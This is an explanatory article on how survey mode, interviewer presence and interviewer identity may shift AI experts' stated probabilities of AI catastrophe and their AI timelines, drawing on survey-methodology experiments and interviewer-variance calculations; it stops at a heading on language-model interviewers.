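# Interviewer Presence and Survey Mode in Expert Estimates of AI Risk

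## What are survey mode and interviewer effects, and why could they matter for AI risk estimates?

Survey mode is the way a researcher asks questions and records answers, whether in person, by telephone or video, on paper, or on the web. Survey researchers have compared modes since at least the 1960s and found that people often answer the same question differently when another person asks it than when they fill in a form alone. Most of that work covers the general public and topics such as drug use, voting, health and politics. Since the mid-2010s, researchers and journalists have also asked AI experts to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction and the date by which it will outperform people at their work. These estimates appear in newspapers and policy debates. Hardly anyone has tested whether survey mode affects them, so the case for expecting an effect is mostly inferred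 from studies of other people and other questions.

### One question, four ways of asking

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Suppose a machine-learning researcher with a vague hunch of about 10% answers that question in four settings.

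In a face-to-face interview, the interviewer reads the question aloud and writes down the researcher's answer. The researcher can ask what the question covers, sees the interviewer's face, and has a few seconds to answer before the silence gets awkward. A video call is much the same, but at a distance. With a web form, nobody is waiting, so the researcher can reread the question, take a break, and change the answer. In a published interview, a journalist or podcast host asks the question, and the answer reaches colleagues, an employer and strangers under the researcher's name.

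| Setting | Person present | Answer | Name on the answer | Who sets the pace | Options in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across a table | Yes | Spoken | Usually confidential | Mostly the interviewer | Only on a printed card |
| Video call | Yes, on a screen | Spoken | Usually confidential | Mostly the interviewer | Only on a shared screen |
| Web form | No | Typed or clicked | Confidential or anonymous | The respondent | Yes |
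| Published interview | Yes, and an audience later | Spoken | Attributed | Mostly the host | Rarely |

An attributed answer appears under the respondent's name. Only the researchers know who gave a confidential answer, and nobody can tell who gave an anonymous one. A survey mode is interviewer-administered if a person asks the questions and self-administered if the respondent reads and answers them alone.

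Schouten, van den Brakel and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed mode official surveys*, list six features of survey modes (intimacy, interaction, assistance, pace, presentation and timing) and find the widest gap between interviewer-administered and self-administered modes, which differ on all six. An interviewer can clear up a misunderstanding, but can also make a person want to look sensible. An interviewer seems to have a similar influence over video. *Assessing the impact of video interviewing on measurement quality* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,692 people to video, web or in-person surveys. Video answers were close to in-person answers and differed from web answers, particularly on sensitive items such as mental wellbeing and money troubles.

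Speaking affects numerical answers in particular. In *Video in Survey Interviews*, Conrad, Schober and colleagues found that respondents gave more rounded numbers in live video interviews than in web surveys. Someone who would type 7% may well say "ten", and at probabilities this small, that rounding raises the estimate by more than 40%.

What respondents can see also matters. Roberts (2007), in *Mixing modes of data collection in surveys*, reviews evidence that people favour options near the start of a list they read and near the end of a list they hear. The wording of written options can also affect answers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience of a book talk at Harvard with an adapted version of the extinction question that offered seven labelled ranges instead of asking for an open number. The 5–20% range was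 labelled "unlikely", and the 20–40% range "possible but unlikely". A researcher with a hunch of 10% would see it described as "unlikely" and might reconsider.

Time pressure in an interview can cut short the thinking that a question needs, according to Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* (2015), a report on a large experiment by the American polling organisation. Without an interviewer, some people rush to finish.

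Attribution can vary within a survey mode. An interviewer can promise confidentiality, and people sign statements on the web. But a published interview differs from an anonymous web form in every column of the table, so someone comparing a podcast remark with a survey average can't tell which differences explain any gap between them.

### Mode effects and selection effects

A mode effect is a difference in answers caused by the survey mode itself, when the same people are asked the same questions. Interviewer effects are the part of a mode effect that comes from having an interviewer at all or from which interviewer it is. A selection effect is a difference in results that arises because different people take part. Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues (2025) point out in *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?* that mode can influence both who responds and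 how they respond.

Selection alone can change the average estimate. Suppose worried AI researchers put the risk at 30%, calm ones put it at 5%, and all of them would give the same number to anybody in any setting. A web survey reaches two worried researchers and eight calm ones, so its average is (2 × 30 + 8 × 5) / 10 = 10%. An interview study asks for an hour of people's time. Those who care about the subject are more likely to agree, so the study ends up with five of each. Its average is (5 × 30 + 5 × 5) / 10 = 17.5%, which is 75% higher than the survey's.

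If the worried researchers become cautious in front of an interviewer and say 15% where they would have typed 30%, the interview average drops to (5 × 15 + 5 × 5) / 10 = 10%, the same as the web figure. A reader would conclude that mode makes no difference, even though it halved the answers of half the people interviewed.

Vannieuwenhuyze, Loosveldt and Molenberghs (2010), in *A Method for Evaluating Mode Effects in Mixed-Mode Surveys*, treat this confounding as the basic problem of surveys that use several modes. The cleanest solution is to assign people to modes at random. Pew did this with 3,003 members of its regular panel, of whom 1,494 answered by phone and 1,509 on the web, so the two groups should have differed only in mode.

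Comparisons of AI risk estimates rarely have that protection. Before the talk began, the Harvard audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range. The median among the 1,321 researchers who answered the original question was 5%. Respondents in both surveys answered alone, so an interviewer can't explain the gap. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares also added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

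Someone also decides which interviews to publish, so a collection of them can lean one way even if every guest speaks frankly. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) recalls recording a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book behind the Harvard talk, that was never released. He suspects this was partly because he took the risk far less seriously than Yudkowsky at the time, and partly because his objections were elementary, though the recording also had sound problems.

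### How an answer shifts

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer one expects the listener or reader to approve of. That answer can differ between respondents. In Pew's experiment, white respondents reported more discrimination against black Americans by phone than on the web, while black respondents reported less. AI researchers could differ in a similar way. Gowers remarks that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view; in others it presumably would be. So it is hard to predict whether an interviewer would raise or lower the average estimate, and the average could hardly change even if individual estimates shifted in opposite directions.

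Satisficing is giving an acceptable answer with little thought instead of working out the best one. Roberts, following the survey psychologist Jon Krosnick, attributes it to the difficulty of the task and the respondent's ability and motivation. A probability of extinction is among the hardest things a survey can ask for, and few interviewers would question an answer of "ten percent".

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording or answer format when the question is logically the same. Grace and colleagues asked some participants in how many years AI would reach a given probability of outperforming people at every task, and others how probable this was by a given year. The estimated time until a 50% chance was 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second. Framing is distinct from survey mode, and *The impact of administration mode on response effects in survey measurement*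 concludes that wording effects are relatively independent of mode. In practice, wording and mode often change together because interviewers and form designers seldom use the same words. For example, a podcast host who asks a guest for a gut feeling about doom changes both the question and the setting.

### What the experts are estimating

An AI risk estimate is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe, permanent outcome. People in the field often call it p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, for the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of that spread comes from differing definitions, since "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly.

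Reports of an estimate can also change its deadline. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026) quotes the remark in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, but a few lines later restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

An AI timeline is a date, or range of dates, that someone gives for when AI will reach a defined level of capability. In their main question, Grace and colleagues defined that level as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast in 2023 was a 10% chance of reaching it by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date for automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same milestone, was 2116.

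### Why these estimates may be exposed

An extinction probability can't be checked against an outcome. Survey researchers who suspect misreporting can sometimes check answers against records, as *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* did with a sample of recent university graduates. Shendruk calls p(doom) a hunch with a percent sign, unlike rain forecasts and the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on long runs of data. Her conclusion that the figures are worthless goes too far, because a hunch can be an honest summary of someone's reasons. But if a group of experts said 5% to an interviewer and typed 10% into a form, no event could show which was the better report. Timelines are easier to check. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade before forecasters had expected.

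Many experts also have no settled estimate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. When asked for an estimate, they have to form one on the spot instead of recalling it, using whatever cues the setting supplies. The gap of about 70 years between the "all tasks" and "all occupations" forecasts seems to have arisen this way, although Grace and colleagues can't say for certain what caused it. Gowers, who is not an AI expert, has read up on the subject and sits on the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute, but still calls himself far too uncertain to argue for a position. Many AI experts may be similarly uncertain.

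Listeners also draw conclusions about people from the numbers they give. Gowers admits that he put off thinking about extinction because he feared that, if he came to believe in that 30% chance, he might not be able to look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. An AI developer who says 30% aloud invites the harder question of why he or she keeps building AI. Some developers give high numbers anyway. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A low number can look complacent, while Shendruk suspects that insiders who give high ones gain from the hype. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported that public interest in p(doom) rose after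 the warnings from Anthropic.

### Reasons to expect little effect

There are reasonable arguments that survey mode and interviewer presence matter little for AI risk estimates. *Sensitive questions in surveys* concludes that misreporting depends partly on whether people have anything embarrassing to report, and an opinion about AI is less likely to be embarrassing than a drug habit. Pew found no mode effect on many ordinary questions, and even a long, complicated item on race and ethnicity drew nearly identical answers by phone and on the web. Experts should also be less prone to satisficing, or giving good-enough answers with little thought, since Roberts links careful answering to knowledge of a topic and interest in it, among other things. Some experts have stated their estimate so often that they would probably give the same one to anyone who asked.

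Kestin and Soares offer a little evidence of such steadiness. They polled the Harvard audience again after an hour of talk and discussion with Soares, who argues that advanced AI would kill everyone. Of the ten people who rated themselves experts, eight chose the same range as before, two moved down and nobody moved up. But ten is a tiny group, and the ranges were up to 20 points wide, so an expert's estimate can change without leaving its range. The polling was also anonymous, so it bears on how easily a speaker persuades experts but has very little bearing on what they would say to an interviewer in person.

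The argument from expertise is incomplete because, as Grace and colleagues point out, their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Questions also don't have to be intimate to produce a mode effect. Pew's respondents judged politicians more harshly on the web than by phone, and their views on how involved the United States should be in the Israeli–Palestinian dispute also differed by mode. Extinction risk from AI is probably closer to those questions than to drug use or whether someone read a newspaper yesterday, because people are divided into camps over it and giving an estimate places a respondent in one of them. If that is right, the shifts should be smallest among people who have defended a published figure for years and largest among working researchers whom nobody has asked before. The big surveys consist mostly of these researchers.

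## How much does an interviewer's presence change what people say?

An interviewer usually changes answers by a modest amount, though on certain questions the change is large. The evidence comes from members of the public, students and recent graduates, so any conclusion about AI experts is an inference. Most of the studies also couldn't determine whether people were more truthful with an interviewer or without one, because opinions can't be checked, but a few experiments collected answers that could be.

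### Answers checked against records

In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau asked recent university graduates about their academic past, including things people would rather not mention, such as failing a class. They randomly assigned each graduate to a phone call with a human interviewer, a phone call with an automated voice system, or a web questionnaire, then compared the answers with the university's records. Graduates who used the web questionnaire admitted more and answered more accurately than those who spoke to an interviewer. Those who used the automated system fell in between.

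The university's files also covered graduates who never replied, so the researchers could separate the effect of who took part from the effect of what they said. Pew Research Center notes that graduates who had failed a class were more likely to deny it to an interviewer than on the web form. They were also much more likely than other graduates to call the question sensitive. So how sensitive a question feels can depend on the respondent's true answer.

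Medical evidence also suggests that people answer more accurately without an interviewer. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, describe a study in which people's answers about risky sex predicted their infections better when they heard recorded questions and answered on a computer than when an interviewer asked. But they also discuss work by Lelkes and colleagues suggesting that anonymity can make people less accountable, so that they admit to more but report it less accurately. Survey researchers often assume that more admissions mean more honesty, an assumption Gnambs and Kaspar call mostly untested. It is obvious which way an embarrassed person would shade an answer about drug use or failed classes, but not which way they would shade a probability of AI catastrophe.

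### What the pooled experiments show

*Data Quality in Mail Surveys as Compared to Face to Face* (De Leeuw, Hox and Van der Zouwen, 1989) pooled 22 comparisons of mail questionnaires with face-to-face interviews and 13 with telephone interviews, the oldest from 1947. It scored the size of each difference from 0 to 8, where 2 means a small effect and 4 a medium one. Between mail and face-to-face surveys, the average score was 1.0 for accuracy against official records and 1.3 for social desirability bias, though only three studies measured the latter. The differences were statistically significant but fell short of a small effect.

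Mail questionnaires generally gave more accurate and candid answers than interviews. Interviewers were better at getting people to answer every question, though more people answered the question about income by mail than in person. But in a 1963 health study, people gave slightly more embarrassing answers to an interviewer than on paper. The difference could have been chance, but everyone who filled in the questionnaire had to sign it. The researchers suspected that people are candid on paper more because it is anonymous than because they are alone. If they were right, a web form that records an expert's name could lose much of its advantage over an interview.

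Later reviews found bigger effects for behaviour that people hide. Gnambs and Kaspar report that Tourangeau and Yan compared seven studies of illegal drug use and found that people typically reported 1.3 times as much drug use on a form they filled in themselves as they did to an interviewer. If 10% of people tell an interviewer they have used a drug, about 13% would say so on a form.

Gnambs and Kaspar compared surveys on paper and on a computer, both without an interviewer. They pooled 460 effect sizes from 48 samples with a total of 125,672 people, all from anonymous surveys in which researchers assigned the format at random or gave both formats to the same people. People reported sensitive behaviour about 1.19 times as often on a computer. If 10% admit to something on paper, about 12% admit to it on a screen. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for alcohol, tobacco and drugs.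 It was 1.14 for delinquency and 1.07 for having been a victim of abuse, differences that could be due to chance.

Richman and colleagues (1999), by contrast, pooled 673 effect sizes from 61 studies and found little difference overall between computer and paper questionnaires. Dodou and de Winter (2014) found none. Berzelak and Vehovar (2018), in *Mode Effects on Socially Desirable Responding in Web Surveys*, cite the 2014 result when they call the evidence on computers and privacy largely inconsistent.

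The reviews probably disagree because they measured different things. Gnambs and Kaspar point out that Richman and colleagues looked mainly at personality and social desirability scales. Dodou and de Winter also worked with social desirability scales, which ask, for example, whether the respondent is always polite to disagreeable people. Answering such a question honestly carries no risk, on paper or on screen. Gnambs and Kaspar counted admissions of specific acts, many of them illegal. In their American samples, the gap between computer and paper widened as the behaviour became more sensitive, from smoking up to heroin and cocaine. The gap was also wider when people answered alone, with a ratio of 1.61 in their model, compared with 1.18 when others were around. If so, both results can be right. An opinion about AI has more in common with a personality question than with a confession of heroin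 use, so an expert would probably give the same estimate on a printed form and on a web page, and the presence of an interviewer is a bigger concern than the choice between the two.

### Sixty questions by phone and on the web

Pew's randomised experiment is the most useful guide to ordinary opinion questions because it covered 60 of them. The typical gap between phone and web responses was five percentage points, and the largest was 18. Eight questions had gaps of ten points or more. Most of the gaps below five points could be due to chance.

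| Answer | Phone | Web | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with family life | 62% | 44% | 18 |
| Very satisfied with social life | 43% | 29% | 14 |
| Gay and lesbian people face a lot of discrimination | 62% | 48% | 14 |
| Neighbourhood is very safe after dark | 55% | 43% | 12 |
| Hispanic people face a lot of discrimination | 54% | 42% | 12 |
| Talks to neighbours at least a few times a week | 58% | 47% | 11 |
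| Black people face a lot of discrimination | 54% | 44% | 10 |
| Very unfavourable view of George W. Bush | 22% | 31% | 9 |
| Very unfavourable view of Hillary Clinton | 19% | 27% | 8 |
| US should be less involved in the Israeli–Palestinian dispute | 37% | 45% | 8 |
| Lacked money for food at some point in the past year | 20% | 28% | 8 |
| Seldom or never attends religious services | 36% | 43% | 7 |
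| Greater US involvement in the global economy is bad | 34% | 39% | 5 |
| Volunteered in the past year | 61% | 58% | 3 |
| Uses the internet every day | 82% | 84% | 2 |
| Anti-terrorism policies restrict civil liberties too much | 50% | 51% | 1 |

People on the phone described happier, safer and more neighbourly lives, and they judged politicians less harshly. De Leeuw and colleagues had noticed something similar in two older studies, in which people used the extreme positive end of a scale more often face to face. So an interviewer seems to lead people to give fewer negative answers and more positive ones, rather than more moderate answers overall.

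Pew found no difference between modes on many of its 60 questions, including those about trust in other people, the importance of religion, discrimination against women, and whether someone had read a newspaper the day before. Answers about personal happiness didn't differ either, but answers about satisfaction with family life differed more than any others, even though the two questions would probably have seemed about equally sensitive beforehand. This is a reason to be cautious about predicting the size of a mode effect for any untested question, including the one about extinction.

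The averages also hide big differences between groups. Among Republicans, 36% told an interviewer that they had a very unfavourable view of Clinton, and 53% said so on the web. Among Democrats there was no gap. The pattern reversed for Sarah Palin, whom 44% of Democrats rated very unfavourably by phone and 63% on the web. By phone, 50% of white respondents and 71% of black respondents said there was a lot of discrimination against black people. On the web, the figures were 37% and 86%. Pew suggests that people may hold back views that could make the conversation uncomfortable. If so, the size of the effect depends on how far respondents think their opinion is from the interviewer's.

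Pew found that the gap between survey modes was larger among high earners on some questions. The gap in reported chats with neighbours was 11 points overall and 15 points among people earning more than $75,000 a year. Income is a poor stand-in for expertise, but this is some reason to doubt that professional status protects experts from the effect of an interviewer's presence.

Of the 60 questions, those most like a probability estimate asked people to rate the party leaders in Congress from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest). On the web, 44% of respondents rated Republican leaders between 0 and 33, compared with 37% by phone. For Democratic leaders, 36% of web respondents gave a rating between 34 and 66, compared with 45% by phone. So a numerical scale didn't remove the effect, and the interviewer seemed to push people towards the middle.

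### What an interviewer improves

The case for interviewers is that people make more effort when someone is listening. In *The Role of the Interviewer in Producing Mode Effects*, Hope, Campanelli and colleagues (2022) explain that an interviewer can set a comfortable pace and ask the respondent to switch off the television, and that people may think harder if they feel they could have to justify an answer. These effects should reduce satisficing.

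In 2009, Hope and colleagues randomly assigned British adults from an earlier national survey to face-to-face, telephone or web interviews. They analysed the answers of 945 internet users. One task was to rank the parts of an address, from the street up to Europe, by importance. Web respondents were more likely than face-to-face respondents to give two items the same rank, and to give every item, or all but one, the same rank. On a second ranking task, about improving the neighbourhood, 4% of web respondents and 1% of face-to-face respondents gave such uniform answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

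Web respondents also chose the middle option more often than face-to-face respondents on 11 of 12 agree-or-disagree questions, although only five of the differences were statistically significant, even at the lenient threshold Hope and colleagues used. Only 47% of eligible people assigned to the web took part, compared with 73% of those assigned to face-to-face interviews, so the groups may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed.

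This seems to contradict Pew, whose phone respondents were more likely to choose the middle. People probably choose the middle for different reasons. Someone who can't be bothered to form a view about the neighbourhood may click "neither agree nor disagree", and an interviewer discourages that. Someone who dislikes a politician may give a score of 40 instead of 10 to be polite, and an interviewer encourages that. An expert who says that the chance of AI catastrophe is 50% could have either reason.

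Hope and colleagues found that people tended to agree with statements about financial decisions somewhat more often when a person read them out, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four statements, and only between phone and web. Agreeing with whatever one hears is usually a sign of low effort, but here people may have agreed out of politeness.

### Video interviews

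Experts now often give interviews by video, so it matters whether an interviewer on a screen influences answers the same way as one in the room. Endres, Hillygus and colleagues tested this in *A Randomized Experiment Evaluating Survey Mode Effects for Video Interviewing* (2022) with 157 people from a local research pool. Participants filled in an online survey, then came to an office to answer many of the same questions again. The researchers randomly assigned 78 of them to an interviewer on a screen and 79 to an interviewer in the same room. Because everyone had already agreed to take part, the interview mode couldn't affect who signed up. The researchers found only two earlier studies with that safeguard.

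Video and in-person interviews gave nearly the same results, and both differed from the online survey. When asked about the country's most important problems, people named an average of 2.5 online, 2.8 by video and 2.9 in person. In the online survey, 31% of respondents left at least one question unanswered, compared with 17% in the interviews. Online, 23% gave the same answer to every item on at least one list, compared with 15% in the interviews.

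People also gave more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer. On a set of questions about immigrants, 36% of respondents moved in the more acceptable direction between the online survey and the interview, while 15% moved the other way. On a set about racial resentment, the figures were 39% and 22%, and the average shift was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of people who moved in the less acceptable direction suggests that much of the change was ordinary inconsistency, even though half of the respondents did the interview within about a day of the online survey. When answers vary this much, a researcher needs a large sample to find a mode effect.

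The online survey always came first, so people may have named more problems in the interview because they had already thought about the question. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between video and in-person interviews. But *Assessing the impact of video interviewing on measurement quality* also reports similar results for the two modes in a larger experiment, which makes the finding more believable.

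Conrad and colleagues compared live video interviews with two web surveys, one in ordinary text and one that played recordings of the same nine interviewers reading the questions, in a study of 1,067 people. Live interviews kept people more attentive: 1.7% gave the same answer throughout at least one list, compared with 7.7% in the text survey. But people were less open on live video. When asked how often they visited pornography sites, 29% gave an answer that outside raters considered uncomfortable to admit, compared with 38% in the text survey. For voting in local elections, the figures were 20% and 29%. About 4% of live respondents skipped at least one question, mostly about sex or pornography, compared with 0.5% in the text survey.

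People disclosed at least as much to recorded interviewers, who can't react to an answer, as they did on the text form, so seeing a face probably isn't what holds people back. The comparison isn't as clean as a full randomised experiment, because too few people accepted live interviews and the researchers had to recruit extra respondents from a second panel. They adjusted for differences in age, education and other characteristics.

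Respondents didn't seem to notice any of this. About 90% of live respondents and 87% of text respondents said afterward that they had always felt able to answer honestly, a difference that could easily be chance. If this holds for experts too, an AI researcher's assurance that they would give anyone the same answer is weak evidence that they would.

### Where a probability of catastrophe would fall

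Mode effects are largest when an honest answer reflects badly on the respondent, breaks a norm about how to talk about other groups, or is a harsh judgement that the listener might dislike. They are smaller for opinions about policy, where Pew found gaps of one to eight points, and mostly absent for plain facts and settled identities, such as owning a passport or belonging to a religion. Berzelak and Vehovar's study supports this ordering. They randomly assigned members of a Slovenian online panel to web, phone or face-to-face interviews and compared answers to 89 questions, which three survey specialists had rated for how much they prompt socially desirable answers. They concluded that social desirability is probably a major reason averages differ between modes.

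If giving a probability of AI catastrophe is more like stating a policy opinion or rating a politician from 0 to 100 than making a sensitive personal admission, the best guess from Pew's results is a gap of five to ten points between answers given with and without an interviewer. It is also a real possibility that there is no gap. None of these studies asked about AI risk.

Pew's points are the number of people in a hundred who give a particular answer, so a gap of five points doesn't mean that an estimate of 10% becomes 15%. Suppose that 100 researchers fill in a form, and 30 of them type 1%, 22 type 5% and 48 type 10%. The median estimate is 5%. If an interviewer's presence leads five of the people who would have typed 5% to say 10% instead, the median doubles to 10%, even though the other 95 answered as before. But if 30 people had typed 5% and 40 had typed 10%, the same five switches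 would have left the median at 5%. The effect on a headline figure depends on how the answers cluster, which is a good reason to publish the full distribution.

An interviewer's presence may affect rounding less when experts estimate AI risk than when people answer questions about things they can count. In Conrad and colleagues' study, 31% of live video respondents gave a multiple of five when asked about restaurant visits in the past month, against 18% in the text survey. The researchers think that time pressure leads people to estimate when they would otherwise count. Experts can't work out a probability of extinction by counting, so they may round just as much on a form. However, Conrad and colleagues also cite Liu and Wang (2015), who found more rounding in person than on the web for 0-to-100 ratings, which are also matters of opinion. Endres and colleagues caution that the two groups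 in that comparison were also recruited differently.

The most underrated effect of an interviewer is probably on who gives a number at all. Endres and colleagues treated the lower rate of unanswered questions in interviews as a sign of better data, which is reasonable for questions about politics. But many AI experts have never settled on a probability of catastrophe. Some of them would skip the question on a web form but might say "ten percent" to an interviewer to be helpful. An interview study could then report a different average from a web survey of the same researchers, even if everyone with a real opinion gave the same answer in both.

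## Does it matter who the interviewer is, or whether it is a machine?

In Stuart Rice's 1929 paper "Contagious Bias in the Interview", interviewers asked homeless men who had applied for a bed at a New York shelter how they had become destitute. One interviewer was a prohibitionist and another a socialist. The men who talked to the prohibitionist blamed drink about three times as often as those who talked to the socialist, and less often blamed layoffs and other industrial conditions. Rice called the bias contagious because it affected the men's own explanations as well as the interviewers' judgments of them.

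Rice had only the paperwork, so he couldn't tell how the interviewers' convictions got into the answers. The prohibitionist may have asked more about drinking, written down only the part of a long, muddled story that made sense to him, or let the men notice what interested him. Harry Smith and Herbert Hyman showed in a 1950 experiment that interviewers hear what they expect to hear. They played recorded interviews to interviewers, who classified the same lukewarm answer differently depending on whether the speaker had sounded like an isolationist earlier.

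Interviewers have less room to misrecord an answer when it is a number such as "five percent". But an interviewer who asks for a probability of human extinction still has to respond to "what counts as extinction?" and "I really have no idea". An interviewer worried about AI risk could easily respond differently from a sceptical one, and worried people have conducted some of the interviews with AI researchers.

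Respondents also react to what they can see or hear of the interviewer. Steven Finkel, Thomas Guterbock and Marian Borg studied a telephone poll before Virginia's 1989 election for governor, in which the Democratic candidate, Douglas Wilder, was black. White voters were 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to say they supported him if the interviewer was black. That difference is about as big as the larger gaps between phone and web in Pew's experiment, even though this poll was done entirely by phone.

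An interviewer's race and gender affect answers most when the question is about race or gender, but they can affect other answers too. Robert Groves and Nancy Fultz reported in 1985 that people gave male telephone interviewers more optimistic answers about the economy than they gave female ones. Their finding is closer to the AI case than the Virginia poll is, because an economic outlook is a kind of forecast.

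An AI researcher probably notices an interviewer's affiliation more than their race or gender. The invitation names the interviewer's institution, and the researcher may have read the interviewer's papers or posts. A voter on the phone has to guess what the caller thinks of Wilder, but an AI researcher who agrees to talk to someone from an AI safety organisation already knows roughly what the interviewer believes. Nobody has measured how much this knowledge changes the researcher's estimate.

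### How many interviewers a survey needs

Interviewer variance is the spread in answers caused by differences between interviewers. If they all share a bias that raises estimates by two points, the average is wrong by two points, but there is no interviewer variance. If some raise estimates by four points and others lower them by four, the errors may cancel out across a large team, but a small team could easily have too many interviewers of one kind.

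Survey researchers measure interviewer effects with the intraclass correlation, rho, which is the variance between interviewers divided by the total variance in the answers. A rho of 0.02 means that 2% of the variance comes from the interviewers and the rest from other sources, mainly real differences between respondents. Rho is also the correlation between the answers of two people who talked to the same interviewer. According to *Investigating Mode Effects in Interviewer Variances Using Two Representative Multi-mode Surveys* (Yu, Elliott and Raghunathan, 2024), researchers regard a rho below 0.01 as small and one above 0.12 as large.

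Two percent sounds negligible, but it builds up with the number of interviews each person does. Suppose one interviewer questions m people, and the variance of a single answer is V. If the answers were independent, the variance of their average would be V/m. But each answer is correlated with the m − 1 others from the same interviewer, so the variance of the sum is mV + m(m − 1) × rho × V. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

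(V/m) × [1 + (m − 1) × rho]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the interviewers inflate the variance. Dividing the number of interviews by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

Take 100 interviews and a rho of 0.02. Four interviewers do 25 interviews each, so the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.02 = 1.48 and the effective sample is 100 / 1.48, or about 68. If a single interviewer does all 100, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98 and the effective sample is about 34. The effective sample for other cases is:

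| Interviewers | Interviews each | rho = 0.01 | rho = 0.02 | rho = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 34 | 8 |
| 4 | 25 | 81 | 68 | 26 |
| 10 | 10 | 92 | 85 | 48 |
| 20 | 5 | 96 | 93 | 68 |

Suppose half of the 100 researchers put the risk of extinction above 5%. If their answers were independent, the margin of error on that share would be about 10 percentage points. With a rho of 0.02, it would be about 12 points with four interviewers and about 17 with one.

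Adding interviews helps little if the number of interviewers stays the same. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of interviewers divided by rho, so at a rho of 0.02, one interviewer can't get an effective sample above 50, however many AI researchers they interview.

Having a single interviewer is worse than these figures suggest, because they are calculated from a known rho. Researchers estimate rho by comparing interviewers, which is impossible with only one. If she nudges every expert's estimate up by three points, her data look exactly like data from experts who really believe the higher figure. Standard software would report the 10-point margin without warning that it leaves out interviewer effects. This problem is common in interview studies of experts, which are usually small and often have only one or two interviewers.

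Nobody seems to have published a rho for an AI risk estimate. Yu and colleagues cite research showing that interviewers have more influence on questions that are attitudinal, sensitive, ambiguous, complex or open-ended, because they have more occasions to help the respondent. A question asking for the probability of human extinction fits nearly all of those descriptions, so a rho of 0.02 could well be too low.

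### Telephone and face-to-face interviewers

Older studies generally found smaller differences between interviewers in telephone surveys than in face-to-face ones. Yu and colleagues give ranges for rho of 0.005 to 0.102 in face-to-face surveys and 0.0018 to 0.0184 in surveys from central call centres. One likely reason is that managers can listen in on interviews at a call centre but not in people's homes. Most of the older comparisons used different surveys for the two modes, though, so the questions and respondents differed too.

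Yu and colleagues studied surveys that used both modes, including the 2021 Arab Barometer in Jordan, a public opinion survey that randomly assigned people to face-to-face or telephone interviews. Thirty-one interviewers questioned 1,193 people face to face, and 13 others questioned 1,212 people by phone. On six sensitive political questions, rho ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 face to face and from 0.03 to 0.18 by phone. The largest difference was on satisfaction with healthcare, where rho was 0.125 face to face and 0.029 by phone. On three less sensitive questions about foreign countries, rho was higher by phone. Most of these differences could be due to chance, because with 13 telephone interviewers only a very large difference can be distinguished from chance. Rho was also calculated on an underlying scale behind the yes-or-no answers, and it would be somewhat lower for the raw answers.

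Interviewers had the most effect on whether people gave an opinion at all. Rho was 0.50 face to face and 0.26 by phone for whether someone answered the question about the United States, as opposed to saying "don't know" or refusing. This was the only one of the twelve items with a clear difference between the two modes. Yu and colleagues suggest that face-to-face interviewers tried to talk people into answering, and that some tried harder or were better at it. Since many AI experts have no settled estimate of the risk, two interviewers using the same questionnaire could get quite different shares of "I don't know".

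Some of this may reflect who each interviewer reached rather than how the interviewer influenced their answers. In the Jordanian face-to-face interviews, the share of men among respondents had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across interviewers, compared with 4 by phone. Yu and colleagues adjusted for gender, age, region and other characteristics, but only randomly assigning respondents to interviewers would fully separate the two effects.

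Their other source is the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey of people over 50. In 2016 it used 382 interviewers, many of whom worked in both modes, for almost 21,000 respondents. Rho was far lower there, from 0.002 to 0.031 on questions about depression. On most of those questions it was higher face to face, though the difference could often be due to chance. Rho differed clearly between modes on three of the 18 items. It was higher in person for feeling sad, and higher by phone for interviewers' ratings of how well people heard and remembered, perhaps because interviewers had less to go on over the phone.

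Answers to sensitive questions seem to vary more by interviewer in person, but the country and the questionnaire matter much more than the mode. Rho was about 0.01 for American interviewers asking about low mood and ten or twenty times higher for Jordanian interviewers asking about the government. Average answers in Jordan also differed by mode, with 59% of people on the phone saying that the media were free, compared with 40% in person. Yu and colleagues think the more critical face-to-face answers may be the honest ones, given the country's authoritarian government. A respondent may be warier of a voice on the phone than of someone in the room, although one would expect the reverse with an embarrassing question. An AI researcher who worries about who else might hear an answer could be similarly wary of a recorded video call.

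### Interviews run by language models

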